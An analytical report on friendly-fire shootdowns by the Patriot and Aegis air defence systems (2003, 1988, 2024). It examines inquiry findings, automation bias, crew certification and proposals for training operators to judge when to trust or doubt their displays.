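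The Army's board of inquiry was much blunter. In passages that Hawley quoted in 2007, it criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment", and judged the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". A rote drill is a fixed sequence that people practise until it is automatic and that evaluators score on whether it is done correctly. Hawley and Mares took the board to mean that units were training for air battles much as they trained to pack up and move the battery.

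This criticism fits the Tornado case well, because the crew correctly followed the procedure for a threat that did not exist. It fits the F/A-18 case less clearly, because the fatal step was an order whose effect the tactical director had not understood or had forgotten. More drill in the new standby procedure might have prevented that mistake, even if it did not teach crews to question a missile symbol.

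The Defense Science Board thought that the Army had prepared its crews for heavy missile attacks. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software, as such attacks would require. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, in an airspace where coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification puts many aircraft at risk. The board wanted operators to have more control, which it expected to require changes to software and displays as well as training.

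The board's best-known recommendation on training was that crews should train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises", meaning events that no one has told them to expect. Hawley and Mares reproduced it in an unclassified extract from the secret full report; it does not appear in the public summary. They warned trainers against simply copying the anomalies of 2003 into their scenarios, because future battles would produce different ones and a crew that had learned to recognise two particular errors could still miss a third.

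These inquiries agree, but they were not independent. The RAF board and the US Army's investigators shared information, and the Defense Science Board heard Army briefings on the friendly-fire investigations and on training. Hawley's 2007 description of Patriot's culture nearly matches the wording of the British finding about reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the same witnesses and documents. Hawley, whose quotations are the main public source for the Army board's views, was himself arguing for new training. The quotations are damning, but they don't show how much weight the board gave to training compared with other causes.

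### The dispute over the reprimand

According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director in the F/A-18 case receive a reprimand from a general for not terminating the engagement. The board had determined that there was enough evidence to do so after the missiles launched. The "hold fire" override made it possible to terminate the engagement at that stage. On this reasoning, the misunderstanding that led the director to launch did not excuse the failure to stop the engagement.

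Hawley called this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows what it was. Investigators who know that a track was false can find the signs in the data. The director saw those signs, if at all, alongside reports from two batteries that a missile was about to hit one of them. Hawley also argued that the crews in both shootdowns did what they had been trained to do, encouraged by their commanders and by a widespread, exaggerated belief in the system's reliability.

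The timing supports Hawley. White radioed that he could see two missiles launch, and they destroyed his aircraft less than 10 seconds later, according to his father, whose account NBC News reported. His father heard this from Navy officials. If the figure is roughly right, the director had only those few seconds to realise that an order to prepare had started an engagement, to doubt a track that everyone else had confirmed, and to have the missiles destroyed.

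The case for criticising what happened before the launch is stronger. NBC News quotes Central Command's finding that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated". If those procedures were already in force, this criticism does not rely on hindsight. But the summary did not specify the violation, which could have been a fault in how the post passed the order or in how the battery carried it out.

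It is also doubtful that anyone was punished. In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Hawley reports only that a board recommended a reprimand, so both accounts can be true. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the investigation's findings, and the recommendation may have been dropped as a result. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

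### Would better training have prevented the shootdowns?

An investigation can reconstruct how one failure unfolded, but because it starts from a failure, it leaves out crews who faced similar tracks and made the right decision. Riggs reported that hundreds of false missile tracks occurred during the war. If so, nearly all of them passed without a shot. Crews may have recognised some as false, while others may have vanished before anyone could act or appeared when no launcher was ready. Without a count of these cases, nobody can calculate how often a crew with this training caught the system's mistakes.

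On 24 March, a Patriot battery locked its radar on a US Air Force F-16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery, injuring no one. It is unknown whether the crew would have recognised the aircraft in time, which makes the near miss hard to interpret.

Riggs describes one crew that did hold fire. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, was watching the other F/A-18 in White's flight when its symbol changed from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they waited and examined the flight data more closely, and the aircraft returned safely. This account comes from unnamed sources, but it suggests that crews of the period could make the check that Echo didn't. Alpha was further from the supposed missile and had more time, so the contrast between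 the two batteries is weak evidence about their training.

For the Tornado, training on false alarms might have helped if the crew really had a minute. A crew that had seen mislabelled aircraft in exercises could have held fire a little longer and seen the label change. They would still have been risking their lives, with no reply from the transponder and little information from other units. In the F/A-18 case, the most plausible remedy is the narrower one of having the director and the batteries rehearse the standby arrangement. In even one rehearsal, someone might have discovered that "ready" would result in firing.

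Neither possibility can be tested on the events themselves, and the records are incomplete. The Defense Science Board noted that there was often too little data to establish exactly what caused a failure. According to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion involved in the F/A-18 shootdown was working.

The day after White's death, Echo's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion's control post and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. The decision was probably right, but the officers appear to have made it because they distrusted the system in general, and their distrust would have been just as strong if one of the fifteen tracks had been a real missile.

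## Investigations of two warship shootdowns, 1988 and 2024

The US military has investigated two shootdowns by Navy cruisers with the Aegis combat system. In 1988, the system on USS Vincennes tracked an Iranian airliner correctly, but the crew misreported the system's data. In December 2024, the system on USS Gettysburg failed to label returning US fighters as friendly, and the crew took them for missiles. In both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, by contrast, the crews' displays showed a missile that did not exist.

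### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which had recordings of the ship's Aegis data. They showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and replying in Mode III, a transponder mode that airliners use. Members of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending and replying in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. An operator had left his interrogation equipment set to the position of Bandar Abbas airport while the airliner flew on, so the Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft there.

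No equipment fault explained the reports of a descent. The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. One operator expected an attack and appeared to have fitted the readings to that expectation, an error the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". This is an inference about the operator's thinking and is less certain than the mismatch between the tapes and the crew's reports. The case prompted the Navy to fund research on how teams make decisions under stress.

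### The night of 22 December 2024

Gettysburg commanded air defence for the strike group, the ships and aircraft operating with the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The group had come to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, the Yemeni movement attacking merchant ships there. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, Gettysburg was the first ship of its class to complete a major modernisation that included its air defence equipment.

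In December 2025, the Navy released a heavily redacted version of its 152-page investigation of the 2024 shootdown. Many people in the ship's combat information centre were in a position to notice a mistake. *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003) lists eleven air defence positions in such a centre, including an identification supervisor, while a Patriot battery has two people at its consoles.

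The carrier launched its first strikes on Yemen at about 5 pm GMT on 21 December, according to Air Force Times. The cruiser Gettysburg had taken no part in planning them. The investigation, quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), found that various members of Gettysburg's watch team did not understand when the strike would happen, how the aircraft would return or how the Houthis might respond. The Houthis fired drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change had surprised him, and he had called his superiors to voice concern.

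While the jets were returning to the carrier, a new watch took over in Gettysburg's combat information centre. The cruiser was also recovering its helicopter, which meant reducing its main radar's coverage until shortly before the first shot. A radar aircraft overhead also had faults. Observers on Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

In the early hours of 22 December local time (11.25 pm GMT), Gettysburg launched a missile in the Red Sea at an F/A-18F that was approaching the carrier to land. The jet's two crew members thought at first that the ship was shooting at a drone, then saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. Ninety-two seconds after the first shot, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18F, according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). It was close to firing at a third when someone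 on the ship shouted "abort".

Sources disagree about why the second missile missed. The Associated Press article *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the cruiser stopped it shortly before impact. The aircraft's crew told investigators that they saw the missile's motor burn out, felt the jet shake as the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, and watched it explode in the water. If the cruiser did stop the missile, someone on board must have recognised the mistake while the missile was still in flight. The aircrew's account is more detailed, but they could not have known whether the cruiser had sent a command.

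### What was wrong with the display

Two systems should have identified the jets to the cruiser as friendly. One was identification friend or foe, and the other was Link 16, a data network over which aircraft and ships automatically report their position and identity.

USS Gettysburg's identification and data-sharing systems had been unreliable for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes at length several crew members who told investigators that identification often failed. Some identification replies from aircraft were out of date when they appeared on the screen. Replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode, sometimes did not appear at all, and some identification data did not match the tracks from a network that combines the radar pictures of several ships. The Link 16 data link had failed for about three hours earlier that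 evening. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that connects the cruiser to other units.

The incoming watch did not know that the identification system was malfunctioning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the returning jets were "unknown" contacts to them, although the investigation found "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly. The display was therefore wrong mainly because it lacked information. The press accounts do not make clear exactly how the label changed from "unknown" to "missile", but the investigation attributes the belief that the jets were missiles to the team. In the Tornado case of 2003, by contrast, the computer classified the aircraft as a missile.

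Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, published an account of the shootdown, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, about nine months before the Navy published its own. He relied on unnamed sources, but some of what he describes is general practice he knew from command. He writes that when the group was under attack, its ships were supposed to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under that rule, a pilot whose aircraft returns no friendly reply can be in as much danger as one whose aircraft is labelled hostile.

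According to Eyer, Aegis guards against this by automatically interrogating a target before launch and blocking the shot if it receives a valid encrypted reply. But his sources told him that some of these replies were getting stuck in the ship's software. If they were right, a single fault could both leave a friendly jet unlabelled and disable this safeguard.

### Warnings and forceful backup

In the Navy, "forceful backup" means crew members' duty to challenge a decision they think is wrong, and to keep challenging it until someone responds. Investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not apply forceful backup "as expected, trained on, and certified", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

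Eyer's account gives possible examples of this. At least one operator on the cruiser had received a valid reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. Another recognised the jet by its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not persist. These details come from Eyer's unnamed sources, though they fit the investigators' general finding.

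The published record is firmer on what happened after the shooting began. At 11.25 pm, the strike group's legal adviser noticed that what others had identified as a missile had "blue tracks", the colour for friendly units. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but the investigation found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. In The War Zone's account of the report, people also ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

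The group's division of authority made silence more dangerous. Eyer explains that under "command by negation", subordinates act on their own judgement unless the strike group commander stops them. Patriot's "management by exception" has the same weakness, because the engagement goes ahead if the supervisor has not understood the situation. The investigation found that the admiral should have intervened before the second shot.

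Hawley's objection about hindsight applies here too, because no single person had all the information that investigators later assembled from several ships and radio circuits. This is a reasonable defence of many individuals for the first shot, but it is weaker for the second, because by then the first jet's crew had ejected and at least one person on the carrier had seen a friendly symbol. Ninety-two seconds is also far longer than the few seconds the tactical director had after the Patriot launch in 2003.

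Investigators placed most of the blame on Hodges, the captain. They judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They also wrote that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Hodges left the ship about a month after the shootdown, at the end of a standard two-year tour. The redacted report does not say whether the Navy removed him for cause.

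Blaming one officer can distract from wider failures, as Eyer warned before the report came out. The investigation also considered failures higher in the chain of command. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote in his endorsement that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and proficiency. He thought a more accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude and more effective backup".

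### Certification before deployment

A US warship normally prepares for deployment in stages. The crew first trains alone and certifies in each type of warfare, including air defence. It then practises tactics with other surface ships. Finally, the ship joins its carrier and air wing for group exercises, which end with a long simulated campaign called the Composite Training Unit Exercise. A fleet commander uses the results to decide whether the group is ready to deploy.

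Gettysburg had little time to prepare for deployment after its modernisation. *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem*, an opinion article in Liberty Nation, quotes a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. According to the report, an inspection in January 2024 found several parts of the ship's weapons system inoperable. In June, the cruiser spent 18 days at sea and intercepted a target with its updated software. It deployed in September.

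The clearest cut was to the group stage. The strike group had planned to sail together for ten days of training but had only two, because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast. One strike group official told investigators, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration." When something didn't work, the group had no time to try another way and moved on to the next item on the list.

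The ships did not make up for the lost practice during deployment. Gettysburg and Truman were apart for nearly 60 percent of their time at sea. The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It had been in the Red Sea for three or four days when it fired.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little integrated training between the cruiser and the group, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. These are closely connected, because people who have rarely worked together may not know whose voice is on the radio or how much weight to give a warning. If the cruiser's team had practised recovering the carrier's aircraft many times, it might have expected the jets that night.

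The group deployed despite its shortened training. A senior official told Breaking Defense that fleet commanders certify only units that are "manned, trained and equipped" for their mission. But the investigation found that watchstanders on Gettysburg and in the wider force were not proficient enough. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain and researcher at the US policy research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that, based on the findings, the ship's watchstanders "were not adequately trained or proficient".

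A certified crew could lack proficiency because its skills faded or failed to transfer to a real attack, or because the certification standard was too low. Eyer argues that the standard was too low. He writes that Gettysburg completed all the required training but performed at a level that would have failed in the 2000s. The Navy certified the ship anyway, he says, because it has too few cruisers and carriers to meet the demand for them.

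Eyer provides no scores, so his charge is unproven. If he is right, an outside examiner is not enough to protect a standard. He says a different strike group was responsible for certifying Gettysburg, which should have avoided the conflict of interest in Patriot battalions, but the examiners still worked for the same Navy that needed the ship at sea.

Fatigue may also have played a part. Some of the cruiser's watchstanders were on duty for more than nine hours, WVTF reports. The Navy adopted stricter rest rules after two fatal collisions in 2017, but John Cordle, a retired captain who worked on the rules, said they do not apply in the same way to carrier strike groups.

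### Was it the software?

There is a substantial case for blaming the equipment. Officials told reporters that the identification problem existed "across the board", not only on Gettysburg or on cruisers. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. According to Eyer, the ship received software with known faults that had not been disclosed to its crew, and these faults delayed or blocked three kinds of message that could have identified the jet.

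The $55 million in spending shows that the Navy considered the faults serious enough to fix. Officials said it was for several Aegis problems that had emerged while more than 30 warships were in combat, so the figure does not show how much of this shootdown was due to software.

If the software's identification fault was so widespread, it was probably not enough on its own to cause a shootdown. Business Insider describes one other friendly-fire incident in the Red Sea campaign, when a German warship fired at a US drone and missed because of a radar malfunction. But comparing the ships does not show that a better crew would have coped, because other US ships may never have had to sort returning aircraft from missiles just after a change of watch and a gap in radar coverage.

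The investigators treated the faults as something the captain could have understood and worked around. This seems to conflict with Eyer's claim that the crew didn't know about them. Both may be partly right, since the crew could see that identification data was missing or out of date without knowing why. Seeing this should have made them cautious about tracks without a friendly label. Instead, people did not properly report the failures up the chain of command, and the new watch assumed that the equipment was working. An article in The Aviationist says that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, but also lists the identification and radar malfunctions among the causes.

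Better software would have been the more direct remedy, because a correct label on each jet would probably have prevented the engagement without anyone having to speak up. The investigation still had good reason to criticise the crew, since equipment fails in combat and they have to know when it has failed.

### What the Navy has changed

Navy officials announced 15 initiatives in the organisation that trains surface ships for combat, but the published accounts do not describe them individually. The Navy also created an Office of Warfighting Advantage, whose job includes making sure lessons from accidents reach future training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands so they could change their own practices.

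These measures target the right organisations, but it is unclear whether they teach the skills crews need. The fifteen initiatives could include many more hours of joint training between cruisers and carriers, or consist largely of briefings. The Navy has released no figures on whether crews now challenge doubtful engagements more often. A senior official told Breaking Defense that he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that could go wrong.

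### Training people to trust or doubt the display

Expectation misled both crews. People on Vincennes expected an attack and reported that the aircraft was descending when the system showed it climbing; they needed to pay more attention to the system's data. People on Gettysburg believed that the identification equipment was working and that the friendly aircraft had landed, so they treated an unlabelled track on the display as a threat when they needed to ask why the label was missing.

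Teaching crews to distrust their systems in general would therefore be risky. It might have helped Gettysburg's team, but the problem on Vincennes was a false expectation, and operators who discount their screens have less information to correct one. Teaching crews to trust their systems in general would also fail, since the investigation largely faulted Gettysburg's sailors for poor training and too much reliance on technology, according to the Associated Press.

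Training in specific checks would suit both cases better. An operator who thinks an aircraft is diving can read out two successive altitudes. A team that sees no friendly reply can check whether its equipment is receiving replies from other aircraft known to be friendly. At a change of watch, the outgoing team can state which systems are unreliable and which aircraft are still in the air. Anyone who notices a contradiction then has to report it loudly enough for the captain to hear, and the captain has to be used to such reports.

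To test these habits together, instructors could disable the identification system shortly before a change of watch, without telling the crew, and then have friendly jets return during a simulated missile attack. The Defense Science Board recommended unbriefed surprises of this kind for Patriot crews. Evaluators could record who noticed the fault, whether that person told the captain, and how long it took.

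Such an exercise would also need to include hostile tracks among the friendly jets, because a crew that takes too long to check each track could lose the ship. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, and Gettysburg had been defending against missiles and drones that night.

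## What Army researchers saw in Patriot training after 2003

Like the inquiries into the shootdowns, a small team from the Army Research Laboratory began in 2004 by working backwards from a few minutes of fighting in the two Patriot cases, but it also watched ordinary training. The team concluded that the Army was certifying crews who could operate the equipment but were not ready to judge an ambiguous air battle. Its reports are the fullest public statement of the criticism that Patriot training taught drills and trust in the system instead of judgement.

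### The Patriot Vigilance project

Major General Vane turned to the researchers after reading the conclusions of the boards of inquiry. According to Hawley and Mares, he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among operators, a "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed, and an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley writes that Vane wanted to understand how the air defence branch had got into a situation where the shootdowns were almost inevitable. He did not want another reconstruction of them. In asking how this situation had arisen, he was already assuming that the causes lay deep in the organisation, so the team was unlikely to blame bad luck.

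The researchers spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 on what became the Patriot Vigilance project. They read the boards' documents, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and observed Patriot training and operations. In October they recommended to Vane that the Army rethink the division of work between operators and the computer, so that soldiers really made the firing decisions. They also recommended that it develop better crews, starting by reassessing how much expertise the system requires.

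The project grew when Colonel Rob Jassey, who oversaw Patriot for the Army's training command, asked for a report on design and another on training. He wanted the air defence community to know "what right looks like". The second report became *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006). Vane's successor, Robert Lennox, asked the team to stay for at least another year and help put some of its ideas into practice.

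The two training reports do not record how many people the team interviewed or how many crews it watched. The team had no comparison group of crews trained differently. It could describe weaknesses that experienced people recognised, but could not measure how often those weaknesses led to a wrong decision. Hawley calls his 2007 retrospective "action research", meaning that practitioners study their own work to improve it. This is a reasonable aim for an Army laboratory, but it meant the same few people diagnosed the problem, proposed the remedy and then reported on whether the Army was adopting it.

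### The train-up for a software test

The team's most telling observations date from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, when a Patriot unit was preparing to test Post-Deployment Build 6, a software update that addressed many of the faults exposed in Iraq. The unit completed its training events, but its soldiers and crews did not meet their performance objectives.

Hawley lists five faults in this preparation. The trainers concentrated on holding the training events and neglected what the soldiers could do afterwards. They did not focus on air battles, although fighting them was the unit's main task in the test. Their standards were inadequate, their methods were unsuitable, and their after-action reviews (discussions of what happened in an exercise and why) gave crews too little feedback. Hawley publishes no scores, so it is unclear how far short the crews fell, and this was a single unit learning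 new software. Still, the team had described much the same faults in its 2006 report, and it now saw them in a unit whose results the Army cared about.

The test showed familiar problems. Friendly-fire shootdowns, and conditions that can lead to them, were "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The system dropped tracks or matched them incorrectly, and units lost their network connections. The Army Evaluation Center, which assessed the results, concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. This finding is the closest thing to independent support for the team's view, although Hawley's team had taken part in the test as the evaluator of human performance.

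But Hawley also explains that when crews are poorly prepared, nobody can tell whether a bad result comes from the software, the crews or both. The testers made the results even harder to interpret by rewriting events to work around what the crews couldn't do. So the errors show that this unit with this software was not ready, but not how many errors better training would have prevented.

The Army also had no reliable way to act on what it learned about training. When a test exposes a fault in equipment, the programme manager has to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator monitors it. No such rule covered faults in training, and the evaluator judged that it had no authority to order the training command to fix them. The human performance problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the new software. Hawley found the same pattern in test reports going back 20 years.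 Officials had often set aside human performance problems as training issues to fix later, and most were never dealt with.

### Why a certified crew may not be qualified

The researchers' critique starts from the difference between packing up a battery and fighting an air battle. When a crew packs up, its tasks come in a known order, and an evaluator can time them and count the mistakes. In an air battle, the crew's next step depends on what appears on the screen, and two crews may reach equally good results by different routes. Much of this is what Rasmussen called knowledge-based work.

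Drills teach skills and rules, but Hawley and colleagues found that the Army also relied on them, along with task checks, to train crews for air battles. They argued that a trainee could therefore meet every task standard and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle as a whole.

This reasoning underlies the distinction between a certified crew, which has passed the required test, and a qualified crew, which can do the job in combat. The experts who called Table VIII a learner's permit were making the same point. Hawley and Mares agreed, and they identified Table VIII as the "limited standard" that the Army's board of inquiry had criticised. The sentence they quote from the board does not name a table, so this is their interpretation, but it is plausible because a unit needed Table VIII certification to deploy.

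The argument shows that a crew could hold the certificate without being qualified, but it can't show how many did. Table VIII does include simulated air battles, and a well-written one can force a crew to reason.

The team saw units practise air battles as well as packing up. Much of the air battle practice looked to the researchers like free play, with crews working through a scenario without an expert beside them to correct their mistakes. If this was typical, too much drill was only part of the problem, because crews were also learning less from simulated battles than they could have.

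The crews themselves may also have missed the problem because they did well at routine tasks. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleague Pierce coined "experiosclerosis" for crews who believe they are ready for combat because they are good at routine tasks. If an evaluation scores only those tasks, their commander will also think they are ready.

### How experts decide in seconds

Military training often presents decision-making as a calculation in which the commander lists the options, chooses and weights criteria, scores each option and adds up the results. A Patriot crew with half a minute to act cannot do this, and Hawley and Mares doubt that experts in any fast-moving job decide this way.

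They rely instead on Klein's theory of recognition-primed decision making. An experienced person recognises a familiar pattern in a situation's cues and recalls the actions that went with it before. The person then imagines how each promising action would turn out and chooses one. Imagining these outcomes requires a mental model good enough to predict what the system will do next.

For example, a tactical control officer who recognises an unidentified track as a jet coming home would normally hold fire and interrogate it again. Before doing so, the officer imagines the next few seconds to check whether there would still be time to shoot if the track turned out to be a missile.

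On this theory, experts decide quickly because they remember many cases, while a novice with the same display and the same half-minute has few to compare it with. But recognition can also produce the wrong answer quickly. The crew that shot down the Tornado was also matching a pattern, but it had practised little with false alarms in training. Crews therefore need varied cases, including some in which the obvious reading is wrong, because another hundred straightforward missile attacks would mainly make them faster at the straightforward response.

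Automation can make it harder to build this stock of cases. Klein warned that a system that filters information may keep novices from seeing the cues they need to connect with patterns. In manual systems, operators progress from simple situations to harder ones by doing the work themselves, but an automated system may do all the work or hand all of it to the operator at once.

Hawley and colleagues had raised a related worry in 2005, drawn from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The first automated systems may have worked well partly because their operators had learned on manual ones, and later operators will not have that background. They did not know whether Patriot operators should first learn on something less automated, and listed this as a research question.

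### Routine expertise first, then adaptive

The team proposed dividing training into two stages. In the first, crews develop routine expertise by fighting standard air battles with few ambiguities until they have mastered the basics. Hawley and Mares call a crew that completes this stage a "novice crew" and place crews with a Table VIII certificate at this level.

Much of this stage would resemble the training battalions already did, with changes to how they ran it. Instructors would need recent experience of the job and some ability to teach. Courses would last until trainees met the standard, so slow learners would get more time instead of being certified to a lower standard.

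The second stage develops adaptive expertise, for situations that are not what they seem. Crews face surprises they have not been briefed on, as the Defense Science Board recommended, and it must be possible for them to fail. Hawley and colleagues criticised the Army's "crawl, walk, run" method because units often applied it in a way that protected trainees from making mistakes, and people improve their mental models partly by finding out where they are wrong. The researchers wanted crews to rehearse known failures, such as a friendly-fire shootdown, and to try to imagine new ones.

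The order of the stages is based on the idea that a crew can adapt only once it has learned the basics. This is sensible, but a crew that spends months in battles where the computer is always right may learn to stop checking it, and the second stage would then have to break that habit. The team cites research showing that people who stop at routine expertise have trouble recognising when a situation has changed, but it reports no experiment on whether crews should meet occasional surprises from the beginning.

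Both stages depend on expert feedback. The researchers define "deliberate practice" as long, active practice under a coach who corrects the trainee as soon as possible. If a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, it has to learn which piece of evidence it missed and why that evidence should have mattered, not just that the aircraft was friendly. The Army already put considerable effort into such reviews at its large combat training centres, but air defence units did not routinely train there.

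The team also wanted to borrow crew resource management, an aviation training method that teaches people to share information, divide up the work and back one another up. Army-sponsored research on aircrews found that it significantly improved performance. Hawley and Mares also cite evidence that it worked as well as keeping the same aircrew together for a long time, which would be valuable in a Patriot battalion, where people come and go. Patriot crews had not tried the training, however, and the researchers said only that it "might prove useful". It addresses the sort of failure that occurred around Gettysburg in 2024, when people who doubted a target did not make themselves heard.

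Klein and Pierce thought that most crews could become adaptive but that most would not. Hawley and colleagues agreed, and expected battalions to run short of expert mentors, simulator time, good scenarios and, above all, time to practise.

### The argument about time

The team based its estimate of how much time a crew needs on the work of the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who wrote in 1993 that it takes at least 5,000 hours of practice to turn a novice into an entry-level expert in any complex activity. He described three kinds of learning along the way: accumulating facts, turning them into skill through practice, and finally reorganising what one knows into a better mental model. The last takes reflection and wide reading as well as practice.

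The 5th Battalion's programme allowed 270 days for a soldier to reach Table XII. At 40 hours a week, that leaves at most about 1,540 hours for practising air battles. Norman's figure covers all relevant preparation, so time at school should count too. The 19-week course for enlisted console operators adds another 760 hours at the same rate, although more than half of the course was maintenance. Even counting every hour of both, the total is about 2,300, less than half of Norman's minimum.

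The programme clearly falls short of 5,000 hours, but the 5,000-hour rule itself is much less certain. It is a general estimate that wasn't derived from air defence crews. Hawley and colleagues also cite researchers who put the figure at 10,000 hours, and they attribute the difference to how one defines an expert. Because the figure can double with the definition, a commander can't use it to decide how many months of training to add. At 40 hours a week, 5,000 hours also takes about 29 months, not the two years of full-time work commonly given.

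The rule also fits poorly with the rest of the team's argument. Hawley and colleagues criticise the Army for fixing course lengths in advance, because people learn at different speeds and should finish when they reach the standard. By the same reasoning, a soldier is ready once he or she can handle difficult battles, whether that takes 3,000 hours or more than 6,000. The rule is more useful as a warning to planners that a few months are unlikely to be enough.

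Comparisons with other organisations provide better evidence, because they show what people with a similar job to fill decided to do. From conversations with experts, Hawley and colleagues estimated that a US officer could qualify as a tactical control officer about eight months after starting to learn Patriot, and an enlisted soldier as an assistant after about nine. Israel used the same weapon and took at least 31 months to produce a fully certified control officer:

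| Stage of Israeli training | Minimum months |
|---|---|
| Initial course | 4 |
| Junior assistant in a unit, observing under supervision | 4 |
| Advanced course for assistants | 2 |
| Officer training, including an air defence course | 7 |
| Junior control officer in a unit, not on alert crews | 12 |
| Promotion and tactics course | 2 |

Only 15 of the 31 months are courses. Trainees spend the other 16 working in a unit, so the total is not 31 months of continuous practice. The content of the training also differs, as Israeli console training covers only air battles and training in the unit relies on simulators. After certifying, officers take regular hands-on examinations, and anyone who fails comes off alert duty automatically.

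An Israeli soldier could become a senior assistant in ten months, only slightly longer than it took in the US. The two countries differed more in who sat in the shelter during an alert. Israel used three officers, all first lieutenants or captains, while a US battery could have an officer with eight months' preparation and an assistant with nine.

US air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports took 28 to 40 months to certify. After passing aptitude tests, candidates spent four months at an academy in Oklahoma City, mostly on simulators, with about two instructors per student. One instructor coached while the other checked specific skills. Trainees then spent two to three years as apprentices at a control centre, where a mentor had to judge them ready to work alone. Controllers who moved to another centre had to repeat the apprenticeship, though experienced ones could finish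 it faster.

Hawley and colleagues did not claim that either organisation had found the right length of training, and they reported no data on whether Israeli officers made fewer mistakes than American ones. If the Israeli officers did make fewer, selection might explain part of the difference, since Israel chose its officer candidates from its best sergeants.

The comparison with controllers is also limited because an apprentice controller handles real aircraft on every shift and sees the result of each decision within minutes, while a Patriot lieutenant may spend a year in a unit without a real engagement. Keeping the lieutenant there longer would add far less experience than a controller gains in the same time, unless the battalion filled the time with good simulated battles.

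### Is training the right remedy?

The team saw training as only part of the problem. Hawley traces the 2003 shootdowns to mistakes that other people made years before the crews went to war, starting with design. Engineers paid little attention to which tasks automation left to the operators, whether people could do them or how to train for them. A series of tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but software upgrades did not fully solve this and operators did not learn about it in training. The branch also tended to put inexperienced people in key console positions.

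Some writers conclude that reform should focus on the system rather than the operator. ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, argued in 2026 that the risks of AI weapons are "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It cited Patriot as an example of human supervision failing in practice, but distinguished Patriot's older, rule-based software from the machine-learning systems that concern it most. In its view, machines act faster than people can think, and this makes decisions worse however well trained the operator is.

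ARI wants Congress to require certification of AI systems before the military buys them, and to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. It bases the five seconds partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. The proposal would exempt defensive systems that must respond without delay, which could well include Patriot when it is used against ballistic missiles. ARI accepts that time is not enough without training and a clear display.

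Evidence from aviation supports the concern about design. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots. If years of training do not protect pilots from a misleading display, a few more months are unlikely to protect a Patriot crew. But the study presents its comparison of Patriot and Aegis as a case about organisational policies and procedures, which include training.

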